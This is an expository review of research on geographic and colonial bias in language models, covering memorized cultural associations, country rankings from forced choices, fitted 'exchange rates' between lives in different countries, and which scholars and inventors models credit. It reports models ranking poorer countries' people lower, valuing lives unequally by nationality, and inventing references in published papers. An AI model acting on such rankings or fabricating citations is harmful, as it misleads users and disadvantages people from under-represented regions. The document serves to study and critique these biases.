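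They then searched Dolma for documents that tied an item to a culture. A document normally qualified if it named both within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text that OLMo-7B could process at once, and mentioned that culture at least as often as all others combined. (If the culture had fewer mentions than that, but at least half as many as the others, the two names had to be within two sentences of each other.) From these documents they calculated a contribution score:

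$$\text{contribution score} = \frac{\text{documents that tie the item to the culture}}{\text{all documents that contain the item}}$$

A culture's score for an item had to be high relative to other cultures' scores for the same item. The researchers converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for all the cultures for which the model had produced the item. If the z-score was 2.6 or more, they concluded that the model had memorized a link between the item and that culture.

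As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 documents mention injera, the Ethiopian flatbread, and the model produced it for 12 cultures.

| Culture | Documents that tie injera to it | Contribution score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian | 400 | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| Kenyan | 60 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Each of ten others | 10 | 0.01 | −0.3 |

Only the Ethiopian link passes. When the model serves injera to a Kenyan neighbour, it has borrowed the dish.

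The threshold measures how much a culture stands out, not how strong the evidence is. If one culture scored 0.02 and the other eleven 0.01, it would also get 3.3, although only one document in fifty tied the item to it. An item that the model produced for six or seven cultures can also never reach 2.6, however lopsided its scores, because a z-score among $n$ cultures cannot exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$. (For five or fewer, MEMOED instead takes the top scorer if its score is above 1/110.) Neither problem seems to drive the main results. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 2, which these items can reach, their main correlations hardly changed.

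### What the model had learned about 110 cultures

By this test, 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothing items had a memorized link to some culture. These percentages count each item once, however often the model used it. On average across cultures, memorized items made up only 4.1% of the model's food responses and 0.8% of its clothing responses. The share was 42% for Mexican food and zero for Trinidadian food. The model had at least one memorized food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but a memorized garment for only 45.

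Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorized items. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing.

Li and colleagues sorted most of the other items into three kinds:

- In a *diffuse association*, the model produces an item for at least half of all cultures, though the documents tie it to none of them. Jeans, shirts, chicken and rice are typical. There were only about a hundred such items for each topic, but they accounted for 79% of food responses and 91% of clothing responses.
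- In *cross-culture generalization*, the model gives one culture's memorized item to another. It put South Koreans in kimonos, which it had memorized as Japanese. Cultures with many documents on a topic tended to lend items, and for food, cultures with few tended to borrow them.
- In *weak association generalization*, the model produces a vaguer relative of an item it knows, such as "long top" for the salwar, an Indian garment, or "vegetable and rice" for biryani. How often this happened had almost nothing to do with how many items the model had memorized for a culture.

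Very common items crowd out specific ones because a model weighs the prompt against how common each item is. Almost every diffuse clothing item appeared in Dolma at least 1,000 times as often as the memorized garments did. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the model would normally write "jeans" 1,000 times as often as the name of some Zambian garment, and that the word "Zambian" in the prompt makes the garment 100 times as likely relative to jeans. The model would still write "jeans" ten times as often, so most of its answers would not show what it has learned about Zambia.

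"Jeans" is still a reasonable answer, since plenty of Zambians wear them. A model that described every Zambian as wearing traditional cloth would do worse against the real-world baseline. The problem is that the model can give specific answers about some countries but only generic ones about others.

The unevenness does not simply follow colonial rank. The five cultures with the most memorized foods were Mexico, India, Japan, Morocco and Nigeria, and four of those are former colonies. Andorra, a rich European state with about 80,000 people, appeared in fewer documents than any other culture on the list, and the model sometimes assigned French items to Andorrans. Population, tourism and a cuisine's popularity all affect how much people write about a place. MEMOED is good evidence that the amount of writing matters, but it does not show why some places have more of it.

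The study is also limited as a test of cause, because the researchers matched answers to documents but did not retrain the model on different ones, which later experiments have done. They used one family of models. They repeated two of the correlations on a later version of OLMo-7B with similar results, though one of the repeats covered only ten cultures. The study also defines cultures as countries and territories. Its list includes New Zealand but not Māori, so it cannot detect a hierarchy within a country.

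### Can a model look the missing knowledge up?

If the problem is that a model learns common facts best, one remedy is to give it a store of facts. This can be a knowledge graph, which is a database of short statements such as (Dante, born in, Florence). It can also be a collection of documents, from which a search tool retrieves relevant ones and adds them to the prompt. Both methods can supply a fact that appeared too rarely for the model to learn, but only if the store contains it.

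Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, object that engineers often treat the databases that supplement language models as neutral. The usual choice is Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, which also has volunteer editors. More than half of the active editors across these projects were in Western Europe in 2018, and 13% were women in 2023. About 20% of the people in Wikidata are women. Editors revise entries on Germans significantly more often than entries on Vietnamese people, and more automated programs add German material than Vietnamese material.

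One study compared RoBERTa, an older language model, with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two versions of it that other researchers had built using Wikidata. The first test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in a pair. An unbiased model would score 50%. RoBERTa scored 58.7%, KEPLER 58.2% and CoLAKE 58.5%. A second stereotype test also showed little change, and on a third, CoLAKE improved while KEPLER got worse.

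In another test, the models had to complete facts about people, such as where somebody was born. RoBERTa was right 19.4% of the time about men and 12.7% about women. CoLAKE was better on both, at 21.0% and 13.8%, but the gap stayed about as wide. KEPLER narrowed it slightly.

This is decent evidence that adding facts does not automatically remove a bias, but weaker evidence about colonial hierarchies. The fact test compared men with women, not regions, and the stereotypes came mainly from the United States. On nationality, the one category close to this subject, none of the models preferred the stereotyped sentence. The models are also much smaller than current ones. Kraft and Soulier did not test retrieval, though they argue that it has the same problem.

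In principle, retrieval has an advantage because a single good document can be enough. A search tool that fetches Parks Canada's page on Inuit knowledge can put Inukpujijuk's name in an answer even if the model never learned it. If the tool fetches only pages that credit the sonar team, the answer will probably credit only the sonar team too.

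## Do models know less about poorer countries and rank them lower?

If little has been published about a country, models may get facts about it wrong, and they may also rank its people low on qualities such as intelligence or beauty. These problems need separate tests, because only the facts can be checked against a correct answer. A model could state Chad's infant mortality rate correctly and still name Chad every time somebody asks which of two countries has less intelligent people.

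### Questions with a right answer

For their 2024 test WorldBench, Moayeri and colleagues asked models for economic and social statistics about individual countries. The answers were less accurate for countries with weaker economies, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026).

A model can be less accurate about poorer countries without being ignorant of them. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world. The models had to rate each place from 0.0 to 9.9, relative to all other inhabited places, on topics such as population density and rainfall. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with measured infant mortality and 0.76 with measured population density, so the model had learned a good deal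 about poor places as well as rich ones. However, the models tended to underestimate population density in Africa and India.

Those models are long out of date, but a larger, newer test covers news events. For *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) collected events from Wikipedia's year-by-year pages for 22 countries and had a language model write questions from the news stories those pages cite. They put the questions to nine models, including GPT-4.1, and used an LLM judge to mark the answers. In 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo.

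Accuracy correlated much more strongly with the size of a country's economy (rank correlation 0.73) than with its population (0.15). But economic size was measured by total GDP, which is high for India even though most Indians are poor. The correlation with the Human Development Index, which is closer to what people mean by a poor country, was 0.55. Some of the country scores are also based on few questions. The test has 31 English questions about the Democratic Republic of Congo for the years before 2023, which all nine models' training covered. Those questions may also have been harder than the ones about American events, many of which made headlines worldwide.

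Results from 2026 are more mixed:

- Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, asked 34 models for lists of three to ten facts taken from Wikipedia tables, and found them weakest on African and Asian content. About 78% of the items are North American, so the scores for other continents are less certain. Giving a model the right Wikipedia page raised its score dramatically, which suggests that the main difficulty was recall.
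- Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGlobeQA*, tested nine models on distances, borders and directions in 201 countries and territories, sorted by the World Bank's income groups. Without help, the models ranged from 0.2 points better on low-income countries to 5.8 points worse.
- *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) got the opposite result. All four of its models made up more figures about the Global North than about the Global South. The paper suspects its own scoring, which accepted any answer within 10% of the true figure and, it argues, favoured countries with small numbers.

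The small gaps in MultiGlobeQA need careful interpretation because the questions test geometry as well as knowledge. Even with the relevant facts and a programming tool, the best model got only 65% right, and a test that is hard for every country leaves less room for a gap between them. When Böckling and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, the gap widened, and all nine models did worse on low-income countries. Missing facts cannot explain this result, but the mix of questions might, since the researchers could not build every type of question for every income group.

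Looking things up does not always make models more accurate. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model it tested judged statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South, and that performance fell significantly when the models used Wikipedia.

Models probably still know less about countries with small economies, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the questions asked. Overall scores for factual accuracy are of little use for measuring it. For example, *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that only 8.4% of the questions in SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, refer to the Global South, and that 128 of those 362 questions are about Colombia. A model could get all 362 wrong and still score above 90%.

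### Rating people from 0.0 to 9.9

Manvi and colleagues also asked models to rate how likable, attractive, moral, intelligent and hard-working the residents of each place are, which are questions with no right answer. For comparison, they asked about things that barely vary from place to place, such as body temperature and the flow of neutrinos from the sun. The neutrino ratings had little in common across models, but the ratings of human qualities were similar, with low ratings across most of Africa and parts of the Middle East and South Asia. These ratings rose with infant survival, a proxy for living standards. For intelligence, the correlation was 0.67 in Gemini Pro.

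Correlation alone says nothing about the size of the differences, so the researchers combined three quantities into a bias score:

$$B = \rho \times \text{MAD} \times a^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of a rating from the model's mean rating, and $a$ is the share of requests the model answered. A model can get a low score by giving everybody nearly the same rating, by rating at random, or by refusing to answer. Gemini Pro averaged 0.54 over the five qualities, GPT-4 Turbo 0.10 and Llama 2 70B 0.09.

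A model with a low score can still rank places. For two OpenAI models, the researchers could read the probabilities behind each printed digit. Suppose a model gives one town a 90% chance of "5" and a 10% chance of "6", and another town 80% and 20%. It will usually print 5 for both, but the expected ratings are 5.1 and 5.2. When the researchers used expected ratings, the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's morality ratings and infant survival rose from 0.10 to 0.55. A user who saw only the printed numbers would hardly have noticed any ranking. Whether such small differences matter depends on whether something makes them show in the output.

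### Twenty million forced choices

Forcing a model to choose between countries reveals how it ranks them. Between March and May 2025, Kerche and colleagues at Oxford and the University of Kentucky asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions of the form "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" In a separate instruction, they told the model to reply with only a name and added, "You have to pick one."

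The researchers used 311 comparisons, on topics from tech sectors and corruption to bread, beauty and smell. Only some of these topics have established measures. The researchers wanted questions vague enough to leave the model some room in how it answered, but not so vague that the answers were likely to be random. The comparisons covered 197 countries, US and Brazilian states, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

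Early tests showed that on some questions the model always picked whichever country came first. The researchers therefore asked about every pair twice, once in each order. Each of the 197 countries meets 196 others, which makes

$$197 \times 196 = 38{,}612$$

queries for one comparison, and about 12 million for all 311. (The states, cities and neighbourhoods account for the other 8.3 million.)

The scoring works like a league table. If the model picks Germany over Brazil in both orders, Germany gains a point and Brazil loses one. If it picks Germany once and Brazil once, neither score changes. A country's score is

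$$\text{score} = W - L$$

where $W$ is the number of countries it beat in both orders and $L$ the number it lost to in both orders. Scores can run from −196 to 196. A country that won 100 of its pairs, lost 50 and split 46 would get 50.

This method deals well with the model's tendency to pick the first name, but it loses some information. A country that split all 196 pairs scores zero, and so does one that beat 98 countries and lost to the other 98, although the model treated the two very differently.

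### Where the countries came out

High-income countries generally ranked highest, and much of Africa ranked near the bottom. In the ranking for "smarter" people, the top group included all the high-income countries, along with China and India. No African country except Tunisia and South Africa ranked above the middle, and Chad was last. Within Brazil, São Paulo and the Federal District scored far above the northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão, where more of the population is Black, Indigenous or mixed. In the three big cities, the neighbourhoods ranked as having "more beautiful" people tended to be whiter or richer.

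The pattern did not hold for several cultural questions. Iran ranked first for poetry, Brazil and Nigeria both scored high for music, and Costa Rica had the best "vibes". France ranked first for bread and for being "artsy", while Brunei, a rich country, was among the lowest for both. Neither income nor a country's past as colonizer or colony can fully explain these rankings.

About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions about individuals, such as who is uglier, lazier or more stupid, and least common for questions about whole societies, such as safety or political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences taught the model to avoid such insults, but they had no access to the training process.

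The researchers sort what they found into five types of bias.

| Bias | Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Text that is easy to collect, much of it in English, dominates training | Much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula scores low for bread |
| Pattern | Words that often occur together shape the answer, whatever the evidence | "Smart" goes with rich countries |
| Averaging | The model condenses many sources into one popular idea | Iran comes first for poetry |
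| Trope | The model repeats a familiar stereotype | North Korea is the "stingiest" country |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for something hard to measure | Start-up funding stands in for "entrepreneurial spirit" |

### How firm are the rankings?

When the researchers repeated a query, they got the same answer 97% of the time. That sounds like a firm opinion, but the settings explain much of it. A sampling setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answer. At temperature $T$, the odds between two answers become the original odds raised to the power $1/T$. Kerche and colleagues used 0.1, so the power is 10. A model that leaned towards Germany by only 60 to 40 would have odds of 1.5 to 1, and

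$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

so it would answer "Germany" about 98% of the time. Two runs of that query would agree about 97% of the time. The repeatability is therefore compatible with strong preferences and also with weak ones.

The answers were also not reliably transitive. GPT-4o and the other models tested could pick France over Italy and Italy over Spain, but not France over Spain, so the researchers had to ask about every pair. A points system can produce a ranking even when the answers go in circles, so the world maps in the paper look more consistent than the answers behind them.

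The paper bases its conclusions about ChatGPT on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024. The researchers chose it because it cost a twentieth as much as GPT-4o and gave different answers only 3% of the time. But the comparison they report used one question, which country is "more LGBTQ+ friendly". Laws and surveys often give that question a fairly clear answer, so two models could easily agree on it and still disagree about who is stingier.

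### The answer a user would normally get

Most people who ask ChatGPT which of two countries has smarter people will probably get a paragraph on why the question is a bad one, rather than a one-word answer. The audit's prompt forbids that explanation. In Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), OpenAI objected that forced choices put to an older model reflect neither typical use nor its current models.

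Kerche and colleagues accept that the format suppresses nuance and that rankings may shift as OpenAI updates its models. But they point out that the programming interface they used is a public product, and that queries through it are part of how people use the system. They also asked ChatGPT in its normal web version what the best country in the world is. In that one conversation, it gave a long answer with several criteria, but the countries it listed were still all rich and mostly Western.

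The audit's forced-choice format also resembles many real tasks. An investor who has a model cut forty possible sites down to five never sees caveats about the other thirty-five. The format represents that use better than a chat would, but it is much weaker evidence about what an ordinary user reads.

The five causes have weaker support than the rankings. The paper presents its typology as interpretation and notes that the rankings have not yet been compared with other measures. The categories also overlap so much that it is hard to see what evidence could count against them. Persian poetry and Nigerian music are examples of trope bias in the definitions but of averaging bias in the results. When a country has little text about it, the typology can explain a low score by the model's lack of data (availability) and a high score by its reliance on the few associations it had (averaging), so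 it cannot predict either outcome. Testing it would require counting the relevant documents in the training text, as Li and colleagues did for food and clothing, but OpenAI does not publish that text.

For the same reason, the audit cannot show that ChatGPT amplifies inequalities, although Kerche and Graham (2026) use the word in their headline, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*. Showing amplification would require comparing the answers with GPT-4o-mini's training text.

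### Exchange rates between lives

Another forced-choice study found a quite different order. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or another number elsewhere, and required them to answer "A" or "B". They swapped the order, sampled repeatedly, and looked for a set of utilities (numbers that say how much the model values each outcome) that would reproduce the choices. For $N$ lives in country $X$, they fitted the curve

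$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Whatever produced this order, it was not a simple preference for rich or Western countries.

The figure of ten is easy to misread. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

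$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

With invented numbers, a gap of 2.3 between the two $b$ terms and an $a$ of 1 gives ten, and so does a gap of 0.23 and an $a$ of 0.1. In the second case, the model slightly favours Japan, and its preferences barely depend on how many people are at stake. That would be a serious fault, but a different one from placing a very low value on Americans.

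Mazeika and colleagues argue that such utilities amount to real value systems, partly because the models' choices are so consistent. In their largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This seems to conflict with the failure of transitivity in the other audit, but the two findings may be compatible because Mazeika's team averaged many samples over a varied set of outcomes, while the other team looked at single answers about places.

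Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, revisited the country comparison with GPT-4o and changed only the answer scale. A hierarchy of countries appeared again on a four-point scale without a neutral option. When a five-point scale included one, the model chose it for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy was largely a product of the question format.

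This is a strong objection to calling the exchange rates "deeply ingrained", but it is not conclusive. A model may choose the neutral option because it has no preference, or because it was trained to give neutral answers about human lives. GPT-4 Turbo's morality ratings, for example, were nearly uniform but still had an underlying ranking. The experiment does show that no single format can reveal what a model "really" values, so an auditor has to choose the format that matches the use in question.

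One way to address this problem is to test whether the rankings affect anything else the models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tried this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models' forced choices between countries were again orderly, and a fitted ranking predicted about 93% of the choices not used to fit it. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks in a pretend competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country.

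Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. That figure combines countries with religions, animals and policies. Telling the models to try hard raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%. So the rankings did not motivate better work, but they could still matter when the task is to choose between people.

### Who gets the paper?

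AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, tested a choice of that kind. A model played a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. In a pilot, each model got one request at a time and approved all of them, wherever they came from. The researchers then gave the model two requests for the same thing, one from a person in the Global North and one from a person in the Global South, and let it grant only one.

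Three large commercial models mostly chose the requester from the South: GPT-4o in 75% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 81% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 87%. Two small open models usually did not: Llama 3.1 8B chose the Southern requester in 30% of cases and Gemma 3n in 15%. These figures average over both orders in which the two people were listed, which matters a lot for Llama because it picked the first person three times out of four. Claude refused to choose in about 3% of cases, usually on the grounds that deciding by nationality would be discrimination.

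The large models were mainly responding to poverty. They picked applicants from Rwanda, Uganda and Ethiopia almost every time, and applicants from Qatar and Saudi Arabia far less often. When two countries had equal incomes, the models showed little or no preference for the South.

These results show that the direction of a measured preference depends on the question. GPT-4o-mini ranked most African countries low when asked who is smarter, while a larger model from the same family favoured them when asked who should get help. That doesn't show that the large models rate Ugandan scholars highly. A professor might send a paper to Kampala because they believe people there have nothing, and still have a low opinion of their work.

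### Is the bias intrinsic?

Kerche and colleagues argue that bias is an inherent property of generative AI that developers cannot simply correct. Even if every ranking in their study were solid, an audit of one company's model over three months could not establish that. It would require testing many models and finding the bias in all of them.

Researchers who compared models found large differences. The bias scores that Manvi and colleagues calculated for five models differ by a factor of six, and the five models in AlDahoul and colleagues' study differ even in the direction of their bias. Size, training data and later tuning all vary between the models, so we can't tell from either study which of these is responsible. But a bias that varies this much between models can be changed, at least in part. The refusals in the audit are further evidence of this, if the auditors are right that preference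 training produced them.

A weaker version of the claim is much more plausible. Any model that learns from uneven text will probably be uneven somewhere, and hiding the unevenness in one format may leave it in another. How training works and studies that trace answers to documents both support this, while the 20 million forced choices add little.

In practice, the authors seem to hold something close to the weaker version. They want companies to pay for and digitize local archives, with the communities' agreement, and to report refusals and performance by region. They expect these measures to reduce harm without removing its causes. If that is right, developers may never eliminate the bias, but they have considerable control over how much of it reaches users.

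## Whose scholars, papers and inventions do models credit?

Who gets named is part of a knowledge hierarchy, so checking whom a model credits is a direct way to test for one. If a model explains an idea correctly but attributes it only to the better-known party, it repeats the division that Hountondji described between suppliers of data and makers of theory. Names are also easy to count, though it is much harder to decide how often a name should appear.

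Human citation is unequal too, so it can't settle whether models give credit fairly. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, cite evidence that scholars in developing countries receive fewer citations than those in developed countries for similar research. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) adds that, because of gaps in the databases, citation counts mostly reflect what interests the Global North. An audit therefore needs to compare the model with human citation to show whether it reproduces, amplifies or reduces that inequality.

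### The representation ratio

The usual measure is the representation ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{group's share of the model's output}}{\text{group's share of the baseline}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the model under-represents the group.

In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model to name 50 leading researchers in a field, and five of those it names (10%) are from the Global South.

| Baseline | Southern share of baseline | Ratio |
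|---|---|---|
| Everyone who publishes in the field | 30% | 0.33 |
| All citations in the field | 10% | 1.0 |
| Authors of the 50 most cited papers | 4% | 2.5 |

The same list looks badly biased against the South when compared with the South's share of researchers, proportionate when compared with its share of citations, and tilted toward it when compared with its share of the most famous papers. The ratio is also unstable when the list is short. One more Southern name would raise the citation ratio from 1.0 to 1.2.

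### Naming scholars from memory

A model can recall names from its training, choose them from a supplied list, or search the web for them. These tasks can go wrong in different ways, and most published tests cover only recall.

Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four branches of AI, such as machine learning. They repeated each request three times, at different hours of the day. For comparison, they made their own lists by sorting by citations and screening the results by hand. They expected the models to favour men, white scholars and scholars from developed countries.

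They found no statistically significant difference on any of the three. All the models named a slightly larger share of scholars from developing countries than the comparison list did, but that could be due to chance. The gender split was almost the same as the list's, which was mostly male.

This is weak evidence that the models are fair. The comparison list came from citations, so a match means only that the models reproduced the citation ranking. A test on such short lists can easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers also counted a recommendation as false if the work had fewer than 100 citations, which tends to remove little-known scholars before the comparison. The models also did badly at the task, with only 20% of Claude's paper recommendations counted as correct, 15% of GPT-4o's and 3% of GLM's.

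The paper is inconsistent about whether models prefer highly cited work. According to the abstract they do, but the results table lists that hypothesis as rejected. The inconsistency probably comes from the baseline, a list of the most cited papers in each field, which the models could hardly beat.

The answer is clearer with other baselines. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports on references from ten models. The real references had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, in fields where the typical paper has 50 to 100. This comparison overstates how much the models contribute to the gap, because people also prefer to cite well-known papers. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) avoids this problem by having six models rewrite the citation sentences in 1,746 conference papers on language processing, then comparing the new citations with the original ones. The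 models still cited popular and older papers more than the human authors had, but they drew less on the author's social circle, which could help outsiders.

A preference for highly cited work will tend to hurt regions whose researchers get fewer citations, even if the model doesn't factor in country. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, looked for such regional effects by giving three models the names of 1,596 researchers from eight world regions and asking for each person's co-authors, without web search. The models recalled the co-authors of highly cited researchers significantly better than those of less cited ones. The gap disappeared in two cases, DeepSeek R1 on sub-Saharan Africa and Mixtral 8x7B on North Africa.

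Kalhor and Mashhadi interpret these exceptions as signs of more balanced training data, but recall within a region can also be equal because it is poor for everyone. They also scored answers leniently, comparing only surnames and accepting near matches, so "Wang" could count as "Yang". And they discarded the worst failures, answers in which a model gave no names or only unsupported ones.

Some of this misplaced credit has reached published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They used the rise in untraceable references since chatbots became common to estimate that papers from 2025 in four large collections contain about 147,000 references invented by AI. When an invented reference carried a real scholar's name, that scholar had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the scholars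 in comparable genuine references. Men got slightly more of this false credit. The researchers did not measure differences by country.

### Recommending a university

Models also credit institutions when they suggest where to study. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, made up 360 students, one for every combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. Each student asked for three universities with master's programmes and a good chance of admission. The researchers put every request ten times to three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

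Depending on the model, 52% to 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or Britain. Llama recommended the widest range, with 481 universities in 58 countries. That is only 48% of the countries in the QS World University Rankings, the list of 1,503 universities that the researchers used. Gemma covered 17% of those countries.

The United States and Britain have about 19% of the universities in that catalogue, so their representation ratio is between 2.7 and 4.2. The ratio would be lower if the baseline were where foreign students enrol, because both countries attract so many. But the students in the study had not said that they wanted to go abroad.

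The paper also describes India as "completely invisible", since it scored zero with all three models. That claim depends on how the score works:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{coverage} \times \text{reputation}}$$

Coverage reflects how many of a country's ranked universities the model named, and reputation reflects how well those universities rank within the country. If either is zero, the score is zero. Gemma and Mistral named none of the 46 Indian universities in the catalogue. Llama named only one, and that university had a reputation score of zero, so all three models scored zero for India.

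The wording of the request also affected the answers. When students asked for universities accessible from their own region, Gemma and Mistral listed Nigerian institutions that they had otherwise left out.

### Who invented the radio?

Italians generally credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russians credit Alexander Popov, whom their country honours with an annual Radio Day. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, collected 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, including the telephone, the aeroplane and insulin. In June 2026 they asked eleven models about these cases in twelve languages. In some prompts they asked who invented something, and in others they asked whether it was one person or another, with the names in both orders. They gave each model all 1,380 prompts five times and got 75,896 usable answers.

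Two LLM judges recorded which claimants each answer named, and neither judged its own answers. They agreed on 98.4% of these decisions, though no human checked them.

Only 4.6% of answers gave one person as the undisputed inventor. These answers were concentrated in disputes with a dominant English-speaking claimant. For insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting overshadows the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, the share was 23.6%. The share was also higher when the question included no names (11.2%) than when it included two (3.1%), so users who have never heard of the rival are the least likely to learn about him.

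The language of the question made a large difference to the results for some claimants and none for others. In this selection from the results, "prominence" is the researchers' ranking of how much a claimant dominates writing about the dispute, and "honours" counts, from 0 to 8, the ways the home country commemorates the claimant.

| Claimant | Language | Prominence | Honours | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
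|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | Comparable | 8 | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | Low | 5 | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | Low | 6 | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | Low | 0 | 71% | 59% |
| Bose (radio) | Hindi | Low | No count | 36% | 29% |
| Scheele (oxygen) | Swedish | Low | 5 | 86% | 87% |
| Edison (light bulb) | English | High | 3 | 84% | 84% |
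| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | High | 8 | 99% | 98% |

Guey and colleagues conclude that models name the powerful in every language and the less powerful mainly in their own. The Wright brothers are poor evidence for this, because a name that appears in 98% of answers can hardly appear more often. Edison is better evidence, because his name could have appeared much more often, but asking in English did not increase how often it did.

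### Separating power from commemoration

A claimant might come up often because his side dominates the world's writing on the subject, or because his country works hard to commemorate him. Both are often true, as with the Wright brothers, so the researchers measured them separately.

For commemoration, they looked for eight kinds of official honour:

- a national holiday
- a banknote or coin
- a postage stamp
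- a state monument
- an exhibit in a national museum
- a place in the school curriculum
- a named public institution
- an official campaign or statement

Each had to have a citable source, and honours abroad did not count. The paper's other measure, which it calls "power", ranks claimants within a dispute and does not reflect military strength or wealth. Bi Sheng ranks low, although China is a powerful country, because most writing about the history of printing centres on Gutenberg.

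The most useful cases are claimants who score high on one measure and low on the other. Bi Sheng, Santos-Dumont, the Italian telephone pioneer Antonio Meucci and the Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele all have low power and at least five honours. Choe Yun-ui and Jost Bürgi, a Swiss claimant to the invention of logarithms, have low power and no honours. If power alone mattered, models should credit these two groups about equally.

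A regression estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. Asking in the claimant's language multiplied the odds of naming him by 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a claimant who would otherwise appear in half the answers would appear in

$$\frac{1.8}{1 + 1.8} \approx 64\%$$

of them. This effect was about 11% stronger for each additional honour and weaker for claimants with high power.

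When the question offered two names, a claimant's power predicted whether the answer repeated their name better than commemoration did, with rank correlations of 0.47 and 0.25. Among claimants with low power, the correlation with commemoration was strong, at 0.80, but that figure is based on about nine people.

Commemoration can't be the whole explanation. Choe and Bürgi have no honours but gained about ten points each in their own languages, while Scheele has five honours and gained nothing in Swedish. Guey and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on everything written in a language, of which official commemoration is only a part. They tried to test this by accounting for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language, but this barely reduced the language effect. Article length is a crude measure of how much has been written about someone in, for example, Russian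 newspapers and schoolbooks, so the cause remains open.

The study provides limited evidence about colonial hierarchies. Nine of its twelve languages are European, and most of its disputes are among Europeans and North Americans. The closest to a colonial case is Jagadish Chandra Bose, who experimented with radio waves in Calcutta under British rule. He appeared in fewer answers than any other claimant with low power, but the researchers did not ask in Bengali, his native language.

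The study also covers only inventions that have a named inventor. Korea mostly commemorates its early printing through the *Jikji*, a book printed with metal type, and through the city of Cheongju, so a question about a person may miss Korea's claim. The study could not have included knowledge held by a whole community, such as what Inuit knew about Franklin's ships.

### Choosing from a supplied list

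If a model chooses from a list of candidates, it doesn't need to recall names, and the list provides the baseline. *Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026) used this design to test for gender bias. The study gave four models the titles and abstracts of 660 articles from 22 fields and had them choose the ten most relevant references for each from a list of 20, 30 or 48. The candidates were works that the article actually cited, but with invented English author names, either all male or all female. Every work appeared with both male and female names, so its quality could not explain a difference in selection.

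GPT-4o favoured men, choosing a work roughly 9% more often under a male name on a mostly female list than under a female name on a mostly male list. Two Claude models leaned towards whichever sex had more works on the list. When the numbers were equal, no model showed a significant bias. The experiment did not vary nationality, but repeating it with Nigerian and British names would test for a regional hierarchy far more cleanly than the recall studies do.

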